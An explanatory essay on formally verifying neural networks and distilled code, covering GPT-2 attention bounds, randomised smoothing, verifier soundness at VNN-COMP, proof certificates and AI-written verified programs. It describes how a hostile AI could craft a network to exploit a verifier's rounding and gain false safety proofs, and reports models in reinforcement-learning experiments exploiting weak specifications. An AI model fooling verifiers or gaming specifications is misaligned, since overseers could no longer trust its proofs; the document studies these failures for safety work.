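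Zhang and colleagues' results for the first attention layer differ in using calculated bounds throughout. At ε = 0.001, the method certified 70% of GPT-2's attention patterns in that layer, and 73% survived the attacks. These bounds can also test claims from mechanistic interpretability. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the layer that detect repeated words. At ε = 0.0005, the method certified one head's main target as stable in all 60 sentences tested, each with a repeated name, but certified the other's in only one. A description of a head's function based on individual texts may therefore be fragile, which matters for anyone who wants to turn such descriptions into code.

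Sound methods have also been applied to BERT-tiny. Zhang and colleagues ran α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that adjusts bounds without splitting, on a version of BERT-tiny that classifies film reviews. They had to replace two functions that the tool couldn't process, which lowered the model's accuracy on the test reviews from 100% to 90%. For ε = 0.002, the tool proved the property for eight of ten reviews, in about 12 seconds each.

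Even the sampling method takes much longer on larger models. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the smaller version. Checking attention in its second layer took about 45 minutes per text, compared with 22 seconds for the smaller version, and the method certified only 41% of the patterns, although 91% survived the attacks. NeuralSAT's developers are also working on larger GPT models with a method called ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite.

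### Running the model on every input

For some tasks, a developer can verify a language model without bounding anything inside it. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for models that choose actions in a small environment. "Memoryless" means that the model sees only a description of the current situation.

A language model might steer a robot around a warehouse floor with 100 squares. If the robot's battery has ten possible levels, there are 1,000 possible situations. The developer can describe each one to the model in fixed wording, record the action it chooses, then check that no sequence of these actions leads to a collision. This takes at most 1,000 runs of the model, and works as well with a trillion parameters as with a million, because nobody has to analyse the weights.

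The proof holds only if the model always gives the same answer to the same description, and it doesn't cover other wordings. The method also becomes impractical once the model has a memory. If each decision can depend on the last three situations, there may be a billion combinations to check. For open-ended text the method is hopeless, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

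Where the method works, it gives the developer a complete table of situations and actions. A short program could then replace the robot's language model by looking up actions in the table. In that case, direct verification is almost the same as code distillation.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a more general link between transformers and simpler machines. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states. As it reads each token, it moves between states and multiplies weights. Because the same rules apply at every step, a proof about such a machine can cover texts of any length, which VNN-LIB does not allow. But the proof applies to a trained transformer only if the transformer and the automaton behave alike.

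### Probabilities in place of proofs

Some methods scale to much larger networks by tolerating a small chance of error. They differ in what that chance refers to, which matters when an adversary chooses the input.

Randomised smoothing changes the system before verifying it. Instead of running a classifier once, the developer runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't easily change the vote. If the winning answer has probability p under normally distributed noise of size σ, it remains the winner for every change whose straight-line length is less than

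R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. That is enough to allow a change of 0.01 in each of the 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph.

The formula needs no information about the network's layers, so the network can be of any size. Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer estimates it by running the network thousands of times, with a small chance, say one in a thousand, that the estimate is too high. If it isn't, the guarantee holds for every change within the radius, including one that an attacker has chosen. But the guarantee applies only to the vote, so the developer has to deploy the vote as well, which requires extra runs of the network. For text, the developer has to add the noise to the embeddings or the choice of words, which again raises the problem of defining a small change.

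Conformal prediction gives a weaker kind of guarantee. The developer draws inputs at random from the domain and measures how close each output comes to violating the property. After 999 draws, the chance that the next input from the same distribution gives a worse result than all of them is at most one in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the worst. The guarantee holds for any network, and the time needed depends only on how long the network takes to run. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a method of this kind for networks and inputs that are too large for its other methods.

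An attacker can find failures that random sampling misses, though. Suppose a network fails only when 100 particular inputs are all in the upper half of their ranges. Random values meet this condition about once in 10^30 draws, so in practice sampling would never reveal the failure. But an attacker who can see that raising each input makes the output slightly worse could find it by raising all of them.

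A chatbot's random choice of words adds another source of chance, so a developer may want a limit on how often it gives an unsafe answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to provide rigorous limits for such rare events. Existing methods, according to the paper, only produce estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. A rigorous limit would help a developer decide whether a model is reliable enough for ordinary users. But if a model gives an unsafe answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who repeats the prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. They could also look for a prompt that produces unsafe answers more often, which a limit for one prompt, or for typical prompts, wouldn't cover.

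Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees that hold against a capable and hostile system, so a guarantee about random inputs is not much use to them. Randomised smoothing comes closer, because its guarantee covers the worst input within the radius, and more sampling can make the chance of error extremely small. Someone who accepts that computer hardware occasionally fails might accept that risk too. The more serious objection is that the guarantee covers only inputs close to one the developer has already chosen, and an attacker can write an entirely different prompt.

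## What has to be trusted in each kind of proof?

A verifier's counterexamples are easy to check, but when it reports that it has proved a property, it usually supplies no proof to check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that these tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, and that researchers have repeatedly found them declaring something safe when it wasn't. A developer who deploys a network because of such a result is trusting all of that code, and trusting that the computer's arithmetic agrees with the mathematics in the proof.

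### Exact proofs about networks that round

Computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits and round the rest. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, the representable numbers near 100 million are eight apart. Consider this network, for x from 1 to 2:

ReLU(ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

In exact arithmetic the output equals x, so a verifier can prove that the output is never below 1. But a computer working in single precision rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000, so the output is 0. The running network therefore violates the property on every input, even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

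Rounding errors in trained networks are normally tiny, so they matter only when two scores are almost tied. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can search for such ties. They ran MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small image classifiers. They started from an image the verifier had proved robust and dimmed it until the verdict was about to change. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image with the smallest margin between the right label and a wrong one. They nudged that image's pixels at random, by about 0.0000002 at a time, and kept the nudges that moved the scores closer to favoring the wrong label.

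They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the networks' convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch, a popular library for running neural networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The method with the largest rounding errors, which is also a fast one, failed for 32 of the 64 images, and the others failed for 8 to 18. So a network with the same weights can give different answers depending on the software that runs it.

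Looser bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that later became part of α,β-CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds need some margin. However, Jia and Rinard also got a false proof from CROWN once they could choose the weights. They built a network with a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, reaches the threshold for switching on but never crosses it. The competing score was fixed at 0.0000001, so a small rounding error was enough to change the label. More layers could then multiply the scores by ten million to make them look normal.

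That second attack matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, in which the AI may be hostile. An AI that knows which verifier people will use could design a network to exploit the verifier's rounding.

Jia and Rinard argue that proving slightly more than necessary (for example, robustness to changes of 0.1 when the claim is only 0.09999) is not enough to account for rounding errors, because an attacker can scale the errors up. A sound verifier can instead round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and allow for the network's own rounding. That allowance depends on exactly how the network runs, so the proof could be invalidated by a faster GPU routine or by a switch to bfloat16, a low-precision format common in large models, in which 256 + 1 equals 256. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool handles rounding soundly, but only on ordinary processors, not GPUs.

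Developers can also restrict the network to numbers on a fixed grid. If every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the error never exceeds 0.004, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact answer. The verifier and the running network then compute the same function, but developers have to train the network with this restriction in mind.

### How VNN-COMP judges near misses

Rounding also makes it harder to decide which tool is right. Suppose the property to prove is that the output of f, the two-neuron network from the worked example, stays below 0.50005. The property holds because the output peaks at 0.5. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0.5 would have counted as a counterexample, and the organisers would have had to accept both it and a correct proof that no counterexample exists.

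Ladner and colleagues describe stricter checks for 2026. The organisers ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of a standard program, and the input had to satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still received full points, but the organisers could not use that result to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. Two tools that give contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points. The organisers acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case may depend on the software they chose.

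### Wrong answers at the competition

In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalised results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 problem sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three other sets (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
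| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers combine two different kinds of error. One is a false proof, which could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. The other is a claim that a property is false, made without a counterexample that passes the check. Agate's errors seem to be mostly or entirely of the second kind. Its developer, David Shriver, explained that a last-minute bug had corrupted the counterexamples as the tool wrote them out. This fits the results on safeNLP, where 662 properties are false and Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for any counterexample.

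SobolBox's two errors look more like false proofs. On the cGAN problems, it missed two counterexamples that other tools found, and its "proved" verdicts rely on sampling. The published totals don't show which kind of errors NeuralSAT's 86 on safeNLP were.

The totals may also miss false proofs that no other tool could refute. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. According to *SoundnessBench*, a verifier called Marabou also reported 100% on a set of vision transformer problems in 2023, but its results turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's result could be a real advance, but the competition's rules can't distinguish an advance from a bug of this kind.

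### Networks with hidden counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* tests verifiers on properties that its designers know to be false, so any verifier that reports a proof of one has a bug. The designers plant a counterexample by choosing a random point near an input and training a small network to give the wrong label there, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else. The region of wrong answers is tiny; in two networks they examined, the planted point was on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network labels correctly. They discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, which left 206 across 26 networks.

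The tests exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. When splitting neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of neighbouring values with their average. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which treated every block as starting where the previous one ends. When the blocks were arranged otherwise, it computed bounds for a different network without warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers, and nobody has established the exact cause.

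Comparing the results of several tools, the usual check against verifier bugs, is less reliable when the tools share code. Two verifiers returned the same false result because both used the same faulty library. SuperSimple also relies on that library.

VNN-COMP has since added a SoundnessBench set. In 2025 every property in it was false, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) stated, so a tool could avoid penalties by never reporting a proof. The 2026 set included true properties, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples, but its one other answer on the set was penalised, the only penalty it received in the competition. Such tests can find bugs, but passing them doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, just as testing a network doesn't prove its properties.

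### Certificates for networks

A verifier can avoid the need for this trust by writing out its proof. The earlier proof that f(x) ≤ 0.6 provides a small example. With h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), the output is h₁ − 2h₂, and two facts about h₂ are always true:

h₂ ≥ 0

h₂ ≥ x − 0.5

If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x. Adding the two facts gives 2h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and doubling the first fact shows that the output is at most 0. The certificate consists of the split at zero and a pair of multipliers for each case, (1, 1) for the first and (2, 0) for the second. A checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that the facts follow from the network, and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

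This works for larger networks because of Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some multipliers combine them into an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. A branch-and-bound search can therefore record its splits as a tree, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. On the ACAS Xu networks, the tool produced certificates in almost all cases and took 5.7% longer on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

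The 5.7% is relative to Marabou, which solved far fewer of Troxell and colleagues' paired-neuron problems than α,β-CROWN did. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that producing certificates also requires a verifier to switch off any optimisation its proof format doesn't support. It proposes proving the property on a simplified network, but the certificate must then also connect that network to the original.

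The certificates can also be extremely large, because a verifier records many intermediate results that the final proof may not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove the unneeded ones. The best method reduced the size of proofs by 37% to 82% on average, and the time to check them by 30% to 88%.

The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes another written in Imandra, a language in which people can also prove the checker correct. Such a checker could catch the average pooling bug if it had its own correct definition of the layer. It would protect against the rounding attacks on a deployed network only if the proof covered how that network rounds.

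Duong and colleagues, two of whom develop the VNN-COMP competitor NeuralSAT, also want verifiers to supply proofs. The competition doesn't require proofs so far, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal.

### What stands behind verified code

The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention can be only 300 lines long because Metamath proofs include every step. Lean also has a small core program that checks finished proofs. Dafny and Verus instead send their questions to Z3, a large automated solver, and normally accept its answer without checking a separate proof. A "verified" result from Dafny therefore depends on a large program, much as a result from α,β-CROWN does. Language models had a higher success rate at vericoding in Dafny than in Lean, but the Dafny results require trusting more code.

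People also have to trust the specification, which no checker can validate, and the compiler, which must translate the program into machine instructions that do the same thing.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, still had errors that the proof could not rule out. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found errors in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover. CompCert also produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected. The proof missed this error because CompCert's formal description of the processor left out the 16-bit limit. The proof still helped a great deal. After fixes, CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrongly translated program,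 despite spending about six years of processor time looking.

Finally, extracted code and verified networks depend equally on trustworthy hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the security of their system rests on the hardware that checks the proofs, which would need to detect tampering and respond by deleting its secret keys. Designing such hardware and proving that it detects every physically possible attack are among the unsolved problems they list. A proof about hardware also relies on a mathematical model of a physical device, and they say researchers would have to put limits on the model's errors.

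### Is cheap checking an advantage of code?

Checking Marabou's certificates for the ACAS Xu neural networks takes little more than multiplication and addition, while a user who accepts Dafny's verdict on a program without a separate proof has to trust Z3. Proofs about code are therefore not inherently easier to check than proofs about neural networks.

Code has a practical advantage for now. Systems such as Lean produce a checkable proof every time, while certificates for networks are still mostly a research topic and may become too large for difficult properties. Programs can also often avoid rounding by using whole numbers, but code distilled from a network that steers a rocket would probably need the same kind of approximate arithmetic as the network.

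Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of Vibecheck in about two months under the direction of the tool's developers. In the main part of the competition, Vibecheck received credit for 1,947 proofs and had no penalised results. Relying on those proofs would break Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that no AI may write the checker, because the only evidence for them is Vibecheck's verdict. If Vibecheck supplied certificates that a small, human-written program could check, nobody would need to trust Claude to rely on the proofs.

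## Why would a program be easier to verify than a network?

Since a small checker could confirm proofs about networks as well as proofs about code, the case for code depends largely on which proofs are easier to find. In the worst case, proofs about programs are harder. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks exist, though they can be extremely slow, whereas Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it ever stops. For example, a few lines of Python can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Proving that this program never stops would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been attempting since 1742. (Turing's result assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have so many possible states that this rarely helps.)

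So code is not easier to verify than a network in general. Any advantage comes from the programs people actually write, where a proof can follow the programmer's reasons for believing that each part works.

### How a program proof works

Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others began to develop the logic of program proofs in the 1960s. A precondition states what must be true when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition states what the code guarantees when it finishes. Hoare's notation for this is now usually written

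{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

For code without loops, a verifier can work backwards from the postcondition. If x must be at most 10 after the instruction "x = x + 1", then x must be at most 9 before it. Where the code branches, the verifier works back through each branch. Dafny does this automatically and passes the resulting formulas to the solver Z3.

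A loop is harder because the verifier doesn't know how many passes to work back through. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every later one. The verifier has to prove that:

- the invariant is true when the loop starts
- if the invariant is true before a pass, it is still true after that pass
- if the invariant is true when the loop ends, the postcondition follows

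A programmer can prove a property of a loop by induction, so checking a single pass covers any number of them. To show that the loop ends, the programmer usually names a whole number that falls with every pass and can't go below zero.

A function's precondition and postcondition form its contract. When other code calls the function, the verifier checks that the precondition holds and then assumes the postcondition, without checking the function's body again.

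### Adding binary numbers of any length

One of the tasks in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers, given as lists of digits with the lowest digit first. The precondition is that every digit is 0 or 1. The postcondition is that this is also true of the result, and that the result's value is the sum of the two inputs' values. For inputs a and b with n digits each, the method taught at school works:

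```
carry = 0
for i from 0 to n − 1:
    total = a[i] + b[i] + carry
    r[i]  = total mod 2
    carry = total div 2
r[n] = carry
```

Here "div 2" halves a number and drops any remainder, and "mod 2" gives the remainder. Let A(i), B(i) and R(i) be the values of the first i digits of a, b and r. The invariant is that the carry is 0 or 1 and that

R(i) + carry·2^i = A(i) + B(i)

In other words, the digits written so far, plus the carry, account for all the digits read so far. The table shows the program adding 6 and 7.

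| Digits read | R(i) | Carry | R(i) + carry·2^i | A(i) + B(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 6 + 7 = 13 |

At the start, both sides of the invariant are 0. In each pass, total equals r[i] + 2·(new carry), so

R(i+1) + (new carry)·2^(i+1) = R(i) + total·2^i = R(i) + carry·2^i + (a[i] + b[i])·2^i

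By the invariant, R(i) + carry·2^i equals A(i) + B(i), so the right-hand side equals A(i+1) + B(i+1) and the invariant is still true. The new carry is 0 or 1 because total is at most 3. When the loop ends, the program writes the carry as the last digit, and the result is A(n) + B(n), which is the postcondition.

This proof covers all of the roughly 3 × 10^38 pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, along with every pair of million-digit numbers. A multiplication function can call the adder repeatedly, and its correctness proof relies only on the adder's contract. If somebody writes a faster adder with the same contract, the multiplication proof remains valid.

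In an earlier talk, Tegmark described such a proof. His group's system extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set.

### The same task for a recurrent network

The adding network that Michaud and colleagues took apart was a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step and passes a few numbers from each step to the next as its memory. A small hand-made version shows what a verifier would have to deal with. Let t be the sum of the two current digits and the memory c. The new memory is

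c′ = 2·ReLU(t − 1.25) − 2·ReLU(t − 1.75)

and the output digit is t − 2c′. The new memory is 0 whenever t is at most 1.25 and 1 whenever t is at least 1.75, so it acts as the carry.

VNN-LIB requires inputs of a fixed size, so the usual approach is to unroll the network by joining together one copy for each digit. A proof for 20 digits doesn't cover 21. The bounds also get looser with each copy. If every digit may be anything from 0 to 1, interval bounds put the memory between −0.5 and 1.5 after one step, between −3.5 and 4.5 after two, and between about −1,534 and 1,535 after ten, although the real memory never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds. The verifier can also split the problem into cases, but the 40 digits in two 20-digit numbers allow about a trillion combinations.

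Induction works for the network too, though. Suppose the memory is within 0.2 of either 0 or 1. Both digits are whole numbers, so t is within 0.2 of a whole number, and the new memory is exactly 0 or 1. The output digit is within 0.2 of the correct one, so rounding it gives the right answer. A verifier can confirm this on one copy of the network by checking eight cases, which combine two values for each digit with two ranges for the memory. Every neuron is stable in every case, so linear bounds are exact. The program's invariant then extends the result to numbers of any length.

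Once somebody has found those two ranges, the network is about as easy to verify as the program. The programmer knew from the start that the carry is always 0 or 1, whereas somebody has to discover the equivalent fact about a trained network, as Michaud and colleagues did for their adding network. Understanding a network can make direct verification easier even if nobody turns the network into code.

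### What makes the adder easy

The adder has only eight cases per step, because its digits and carry are whole numbers. Exact arithmetic also keeps the invariant a simple equation. If each pass could add an error of 0.001 to the carry, the error could reach 1 after 1,000 passes, and the invariant would have to account for it. The hand-made network avoids this because each step resets the memory to exactly 0 or 1.

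Induction lets one proof cover inputs of every length, and the contract lets other functions use the adder without anyone repeating the proof. Meaningful names help less directly. If somebody renamed "carry" to "x7", Dafny would accept the same proof, but a person or an AI looking for the invariant would lose a useful hint.

Whole-number states and a step that repeats make a system easier to verify, whether or not it is written in a language like Python or Dafny. Networks can have these features too, and not all programs do. But a programmer can choose them in advance, whereas ordinary training optimizes a network only for good outputs.

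### seL4 and CompCert

People can verify much larger programs than a ten-line loop, but the work has been slow. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the first proof of seL4, the operating-system kernel that Ammann cites. They proved that about 8,700 lines of C behave only as a more abstract description of the kernel allows, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code were correct.

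The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on methods and tools that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the researchers found another 144 during the proof. They also made 54 changes just to make the code easier to verify.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, shows how much dividing a program into parts helps with verification. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that the machine instructions CompCert produces behave as the original C program requires. The 2009 version translates a program in 14 passes. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and these proofs combine into one for the whole translation. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, about three-quarters of them proof.

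Max Tan, a student of Tegmark's at MIT, writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof per line of code. The seL4 proof needed about 23 lines per line of code. At seL4's rate of effort, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years. Tan notes that people have mostly verified a narrow set of critical components, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography, and left the software around them unverified.

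Even then, the proof may not cover the exact code that runs. Amazon has verified Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. But according to Tan, the formal specification is in Lean and the production code is in Rust, and Amazon uses testing to check that the two agree.

### The competition for program verifiers

In the seL4 and CompCert projects, people supplied the invariants. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), held every year since 2012, tests tools that have to find them automatically. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest competition, which included 36,402 tasks on C programs. Each tool had up to 15 minutes of processor time per task.

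The tasks cover six properties: a program never calls a certain function (which programmers can use to signal any error), uses memory safely, releases all the memory it takes, never overflows its integers, keeps parallel threads from interfering with each other's data, and eventually stops. Most of these are basic requirements for almost any program.

The overall winner, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 tasks (45%) and gave ten wrong answers, including three proofs of false properties. CPAchecker solved more tasks, 21,632 (59%), with four false alarms and no false proofs, but came second because the scoring weights small and large categories equally. Mopsa won the category based on real software, such as Linux device drivers, solving 1,920 of 4,394 tasks. Beyer and Strejček conclude that even the best tools "are far from solving all benchmarks".

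α,β-CROWN settled every instance in several of the problem sets at VNN-COMP, but this doesn't mean that networks are easier to verify than programs. Researchers choose the problems for both competitions, and many VNN-COMP properties cover only a tiny neighbourhood around one input. The SV-COMP results do show that being written as code is not enough to make something easy to verify automatically.

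SV-COMP also requires evidence for many answers. For a proof, this is typically a file of invariants that a second tool can use to redo the proof. UAutomizer gave another 736 correct answers that earned no points because no other tool confirmed its evidence. For some kinds of task, including all memory-safety tasks, tools don't have to provide evidence for their proofs, because the file formats can't yet express it.

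### How well AI writes verified code

AI could make programs much easier to verify, since it can propose the invariants that people used to work out by hand. Tegmark relies on this when he cites success rates for vericoding, where an AI writes both the code and the proof.

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine language models from 2025. If the checker rejected an answer, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts. The rates that Tegmark cites are the share of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved, and the best single models solved considerably fewer.

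| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, arithmetic on long numbers, any model | 48% | 5% | 13% |

The reported rise from 68% to 96% in proving existing code correct also compares a single model's result, from 2024, with the combined result of several models. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, which is still a large improvement in about a year.

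Most of the vericoding tasks require a single function, and models can typically solve them in fewer than 100 lines. The binary adder is one of 62 tasks about numbers of any length, which were harder than average even with ten attempts at each. The models generally had little trouble writing the code but struggled more with the proofs, which in Dafny and Verus meant adding the right invariants. Longer solutions were also more likely to fail.

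Some of the successes prove less than they seem to. In a sample the researchers inspected, about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlgoVeri* that the many easy tasks inflated these rates. They wrote equivalent specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex had the best Dafny result, at 43%, but scored 12% in both Verus and Lean. Gemini-3 Flash scored 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean.

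Many of these algorithms need an invariant about a whole data structure. For example, a red-black tree keeps its data sorted and colours each item red or black. Every path from the top of the tree to the bottom must pass through the same number of black items, which stops any path from becoming too long. Zhao and colleagues say that a rotation, which rearranges a few neighbouring items, is relatively easy to verify. Adding an item is much harder to verify, because the proof must show that the rule about black items still holds for the entire tree.

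Dafny accepted 56% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions, but another language model then rejected some of them for cheating or for not using the requested algorithm. A solution that uses a different algorithm can still be correct. For instance, some programs left out a step that makes an algorithm fast, but the specification didn't require speed.

A proof that a program is correct doesn't guarantee that it runs fast enough to use, which matters for the claim that verified code can match a network's performance. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers translated those 52 programs into Python and ran them on the original tests, only six passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and two used too much memory, though the translation into Python may have caused some of the slowness.

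Tan found that training models on the verifier's results can also reward them for exploiting weak specifications. In one experiment, the average reward for verified Dafny code rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to satisfy the specifications without solving the intended problems. After he removed the weak specifications and let models revise their answers, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

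Results are even weaker for large projects. Tegmark said in 2025 that his group was working to verify the messaging app Signal. Tan built a test from the effort to verify a cryptography library that Signal uses, and calls the preliminary results weak. More recent models might do better, but none of these tests involves a program that translates, holds a conversation or does anything else on the scale of a large language model.

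### Would a messy network become messy code?

The main objection to code distillation is that the messiness Tegmark and Omohundro see in language models may come from what the models have learned. If so, any faithful program would be messy too. For example, if a model's ability to translate depends on billions of small adjustments, a program with the same ability may also need them and could be as hard to verify as the weights.

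How a program uses its constants matters more than how many it has. Suppose a program contains a table of a billion numbers and returns whichever one the user asks for. To prove that the answer is never more than 100, a verifier only has to check each entry once. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the table, so even a billion entries are manageable. If the program instead multiplies the numbers by uncertain quantities, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers, the verifier can't check each number separately. It has to consider their combined effect, as it does for a network.

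The objection is therefore weaker for facts than for skills. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold up to 250 gigabytes of facts. A program with the same knowledge would need about as much data, but it could keep the facts in a database, where a developer could inspect or delete each one. Choosing a word in a translation is different because many weak clues can affect the choice at once.

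Some properties don't depend on the weights. A program that runs a transformer consists mostly of loops that multiply and add lists of numbers. Somebody could prove that it never reads outside its memory and that it finishes after each token, whatever the weights are. The same proof would apply to the software that runs the original network, so there is no need to extract anything to verify such properties. Copying the weights into a program doesn't help with properties that do depend on them, such as whether a model ever reveals a password.

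So the program has to gain something during extraction. The adder gained whole-number states and a clear invariant, but it isn't obvious that a large model's skills would. Some skills may depend on quantities that really are continuous, such as how likely a sentence is to be sarcastic, and rounding these to a few values could lose part of the skill. Induction might carry over more easily, since a language model already repeats the same calculation for each token, but someone would still have to find an invariant that every reply preserves.

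It's also uncertain whether the code would split into useful parts. An AI could divide any program into 10,000 functions, but this makes proofs easier only if each function's contract is much simpler than the function itself. If each function's behaviour depends on the details of hundreds of others, its contract has to include those details. Even seL4, a kernel designed for verification, took years of work on invariants.

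### Replies to the objection

Tegmark's rocket example suggests one reply, which is that nobody needs to extract everything. The code for a single task could be far smaller than the model, and engineers already write verified software for some tasks that people can describe precisely. But users value general-purpose AI partly because it can handle requests no one anticipated.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified tools, but argues that they are not a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who built such tools *instead of* generally capable AI would have less capable products than competitors who deployed their networks. Tegmark would address this pressure by outlawing AGI that lacks at least a quantitative safety bound, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without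 one. Such a law could stop developers from deploying networks, but it wouldn't make the extracted programs more capable.

The other reply is that networks may contain simple structure that is hard to see in the weights. The weights of the adding network looked like arbitrary decimals, yet four clusters in its memory were enough to explain what it did. If large models also contain many simple mechanisms, an AI might recover them and write each one as a short function, even for skills that look hopelessly complicated to a person.

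There is only indirect evidence for or against the existence of short programs for tasks such as translation and conversation. Successful extractions from small networks show that messy weights can compute something simple, but the tasks in those experiments, such as addition, had short programs to begin with. The results therefore don't show that more complex tasks have them too. People tried for decades to write translation software by hand, and the results were much worse than those of neural networks. They couldn't find a good compact program, but a capable AI might.

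When an AI writes a program from a specification, the program doesn't inherit a network's messy structure, because the AI can choose whole numbers, simple loops and small functions. However, the specification has to describe the desired skill. "The result's value is the sum of the inputs' values" completely describes addition, but nobody can describe pictures of cats this way, and the best available description may be a trained network. A proof that the program agrees with that network would have to involve the network's weights.

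Requirements about the physical world, like those about fraudulent emails, are as hard to specify for code as for networks. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals that would require understanding what DNA does in the human body ask for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A program that screens DNA orders against a fixed list of known dangerous sequences could have a simple specification and proof. But proving that no order it accepts could harm anyone would first require defining harm in terms of DNA.

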